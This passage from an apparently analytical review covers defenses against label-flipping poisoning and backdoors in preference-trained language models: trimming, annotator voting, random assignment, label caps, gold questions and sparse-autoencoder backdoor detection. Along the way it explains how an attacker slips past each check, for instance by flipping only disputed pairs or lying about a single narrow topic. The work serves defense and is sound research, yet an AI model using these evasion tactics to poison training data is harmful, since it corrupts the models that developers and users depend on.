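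The results are less encouraging at lower poisoning rates. In smaller tests on three datasets, with 5% of the labels flipped, every method with a penalty ended up further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO. On HH-RLHF, for example, the distance was 0.039 with the penalty and 0.015 without it. Trimming alone brought no real benefit either. Yang and colleagues tested no attack below 5%.

These tests also provide little evidence about narrow attacks. The attacker wanted to reverse the whole policy, and at a 5% poisoning rate could cancel only about a third of the gradient opposing that reversal. The distance is an average over ordinary prompts, so a change in heater advice would hardly affect it.

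Trim-K's score ignores the subject of a pair, so whether it would remove flipped heater pairs depends on how much their two answers differ. It might do best against the attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues, who poisoned the pairs with the largest margins, because a large margin usually requires a large difference in features. But it would also remove many honest pairs whose answers contrast sharply, such as a refusal next to a harmful answer, and these are probably the clearest examples for teaching safety.

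The developer also has to choose K, and the guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels. Yang and colleagues tried choosing K by comparing each result with a policy trained on clean labels. The true flip rate was 20%, but only 15 of their 36 choices allowed for a rate that high. A developer who suspects poisoning wouldn't have a clean policy to compare with.

The proofs cover only log-linear policies. In a small test with a network of eight hidden units, the distance was 0.141 with the penalty alone. Trimming lowered it to 0.115, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. This is promising, but the network is tiny compared with a language model whose features all change during training.

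### Three votes instead of one

A developer can collect three labels for each pair and train on the majority. Call a label an error if it differs from what most honest annotators would choose, and let e be the chance that an honest annotator makes one. If errors are independent, the majority among three honest annotators is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If one of the three is an attacker who always votes for the wrong answer, a single honest error is enough to give the attacker a majority. The probability becomes

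1 − (1 − e)²

| Honest error rate | Wrong majority without an attacker | Wrong majority with one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 16% | 7% | 29% |
| 25% | 16% | 44% |
| 37% | 31% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |

Honest annotators mislabel about 24% of HH-RLHF pairs by the earlier estimate, or 37% if the researchers' labels were always right. An attacker would therefore win roughly half the time on such data, compared with 4% on pairs where honest annotators almost never disagree.

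Voting protects even less if the attacker supplies a fixed share of all the labels, because tripling the number of labels also triples the attacker's. Suppose the attacker supplies 4%. With one label per pair, the attacker would label 8 of the 200 heater pairs and, if honest annotators err 25% of the time, change the outcome of about 6. With three labels per pair, the attacker would label 24 pairs and change about 7. The attacker has to do three times the work, but the developer pays three times as much and is no safer. If honest annotators erred only 2% of the time, voting would cut the number of changed outcomes from about 8 to about 1.

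More votes help somewhat. If honest annotators err 25% of the time, a panel of five with one attacker reaches a wrong majority 26% of the time, compared with 10% if all five are honest. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that small panels are unstable even without an attacker.

A developer can give more weight to reliable annotators instead of counting all votes equally. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the most likely true preferences and each annotator's reliability by updating each in turn, then gives pairs with dependable labels more weight in training. This should reduce the influence of an annotator who is careless about everything. It would do much less against an attacker who labels 1,600 pairs and lies only about the 8 on heaters, because that person's overall record would look excellent.

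### Controlling who labels what

Random assignment limits narrow attacks much more directly. Erasing the preference for cautious heater advice takes 50 flips among the 150 cautious labels. If the developer collects one label per pair and assigns pairs at random, an attacker would need to supply about a third of all labels to get 50 of those pairs. An attacker who supplies 4% would get about 6 of them, and flipping those would lower the margin only from 1.10 to 0.94.

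This protection depends on a large pool of annotators for each subject. If only five specialists are qualified to judge heater safety, one of them would label about 30 of the cautious pairs, enough to lower the margin to 0.41. Medical and legal questions may have the same problem, and bad advice on them could do a lot of harm.

Random assignment doesn't protect against a trigger if annotators also write the prompts they label. Rando and Tramèr suggest separating the two jobs, which would help. Suppose 20 people contribute equally and two of them are working together. One writes 212 prompts containing a trigger, and the developer sends each prompt to a random person other than its author. The accomplice would receive about 11 of them. Honest annotators would label the other 201, and most of their labels would probably favor the safer answer, so the model would learn not to reward harmful answers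 after the trigger.

Separating the jobs of writing prompts and choosing between responses makes some kinds of data harder to collect. In long conversations like those in HH-RLHF, a separate annotator would have to read the conversation so far before each choice, and the person writing the prompts would have to wait for that choice.

A cap on each person's labels works alongside random assignment. Under a 1% cap, an attacker who wanted to supply 4% of HH-RLHF, as its prolific workers did, would have had to recruit or invent three more annotators. Caps are easier to evade when the labels come from ordinary users, because anyone can open several accounts, but they would still add to the attacker's work. If a developer used at most five ratings per account, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the 200 poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment.

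The developer should also record who wrote each prompt, who labeled it and which batch it came from. Without these records, nobody can assign pairs to independent people, enforce a cap, or pool weak evidence by annotator. For public datasets, the developer could detect edits to a copy by comparing it with a digital fingerprint of the original file. This comparison would not detect poison already in the original, or labels that a dishonest training platform changes after the developer's last check.

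None of the poisoning experiments described here tested random assignment, caps or separate prompt writers. The closest test is the simulation in *Best-of-Venom*, where a reward model trained on separate, clean data initially rejected most of the planted answers.

### Questions with known answers

Many labeling projects mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows, often called gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adapts the idea to preference data by choosing pairs whose answer is highly certain. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a person provides.

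For someone who labels 1,701 pairs, that means 41 gold questions. If they flip 212 labels at random, they should get about 5 of the 41 wrong, which would stand out if honest people almost never miss one. But if they lie only about heaters, which make up 0.5% of the pairs, there is less than a 20% chance that any of the 41 questions is about heaters.

Gold questions have a more basic weakness against this kind of attack. They need an answer that nearly everyone agrees on, but a careful attacker flips labels only where people disagree, and so can answer every gold question honestly. Gold questions can force an attacker to avoid flipping the clearest pairs, but they can't detect flipped labels on disputed ones.

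Annotators can also learn to recognize gold questions if the developer reuses a small pool, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* notes that they can collude to defeat the check. According to the 2018 survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, the biggest threat to this kind of check is a task where one answer is far more common than the others. If the safe answer is correct on 95% of the gold questions, an annotator who always picks it will pass without reading anything.

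### Looking inside the trained model

If poisoned labels get through collection and training, a developer can still look for traces in the model. Three recent studies do this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to. None of the studies tested whether this method can find a backdoor planted through a low rate of poisoned preference pairs.

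*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to small Llama reward models trained on about 102,000 safety pairs. The researchers looked for features that were much more active in either the preferred or the rejected answers, and used GPT-4o to pick 32 related to safety. They then scored each pair by how much safer its preferred answer looked than the rejected one.

Flipping the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and training new reward models showed that the scores mattered. Flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 510, lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score on RewardBench from 92.3 to 83.1, while its score for ordinary chat fell only from 89.4 to 89.1. Flipping the same number at random didn't lower the safety score. A low rate of chosen flips, with no trigger and no change to the text, can therefore reduce a reward model's accuracy on safety in particular.

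The same scores can help clean a dataset. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the 1-billion-parameter model's safety score to 94.2, and removing more brought no further gain. Shi and colleagues did not try to recover labels they had flipped. Their method would probably work well against their own attack, because flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score and moves the safest-looking pairs to the bottom of the ranking. An attacker who flips close calls would be much harder to catch, because those pairs score near zero before and after the flip.

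*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports much higher detection rates for a known backdoor. The researchers took a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had trained with 10% poisoned data, and trained a classifier to recognize when the trigger SUDO had reversed the reward model's preference. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time with sparse features, compared with 54.3% with raw activations. Suppressing the features most activated by the trigger restored the correct preference in 95.1% of affected pairs, and the model still ranked 95.6% of ordinary pairs correctly.

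These figures come from a high poisoning rate and a classifier trained on examples containing the trigger. A developer who has such examples could search the prompts for SUDO. The accuracy is also too low for screening everyday traffic. If 10 in 10,000 prompts contained the trigger and the classifier were wrong 7.3% of the time for prompts with and without it, it would flag about 9 triggered prompts and 729 ordinary ones.

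Detecting a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows would be more useful. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested whether different backdoors rely on the same internal features. They planted three backdoors in copies of Qwen3-8B and compared each copy with the clean model on the same triggered prompts. Five features ranked among the ten most changed in at least two of the three copies.

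They then trained a classifier on one backdoor, which unlocked harmful answers, and tested it on other backdoors without retraining. The AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the classifier would catch 10% to 34% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 5%. The best single feature for each model did better, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.87, but a developer would have to know in advance which feature to use.

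Changing the features was more effective than measuring them. Amplifying one feature made the backdoored models show the planted behavior without the trigger, on 89% of clean prompts for one backdoor and 78% for another. The resulting answers could supply the example that data attribution needs. Testers would also have to make the same change to a clean model, in case the change produces strange answers in any model.

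Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the shared features during fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced how often the backdoor for harmful answers succeeded from 95% to 3%. A developer could copy this defense without knowing the attacker's trigger, by planting backdoors in a test model and finding the features they share. But it doesn't always work. The success rate of a backdoor for unsafe advice in Gemma-3-4B fell only from 32% to 29%. Backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests were also harder to suppress, perhaps because they use the same mechanisms as normal refusals.

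All of these backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning or direct changes to the weights, so it is unclear whether preference tuning would produce the same features. Blocking those features might also interfere with what a model learns from honest pairs about when to refuse. The method may not apply to a narrow behavior without a trigger, either. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the shared features switch the model from one mode of behavior to another, but a model that gives everyone the same bad heater advice does not have to switch modes.
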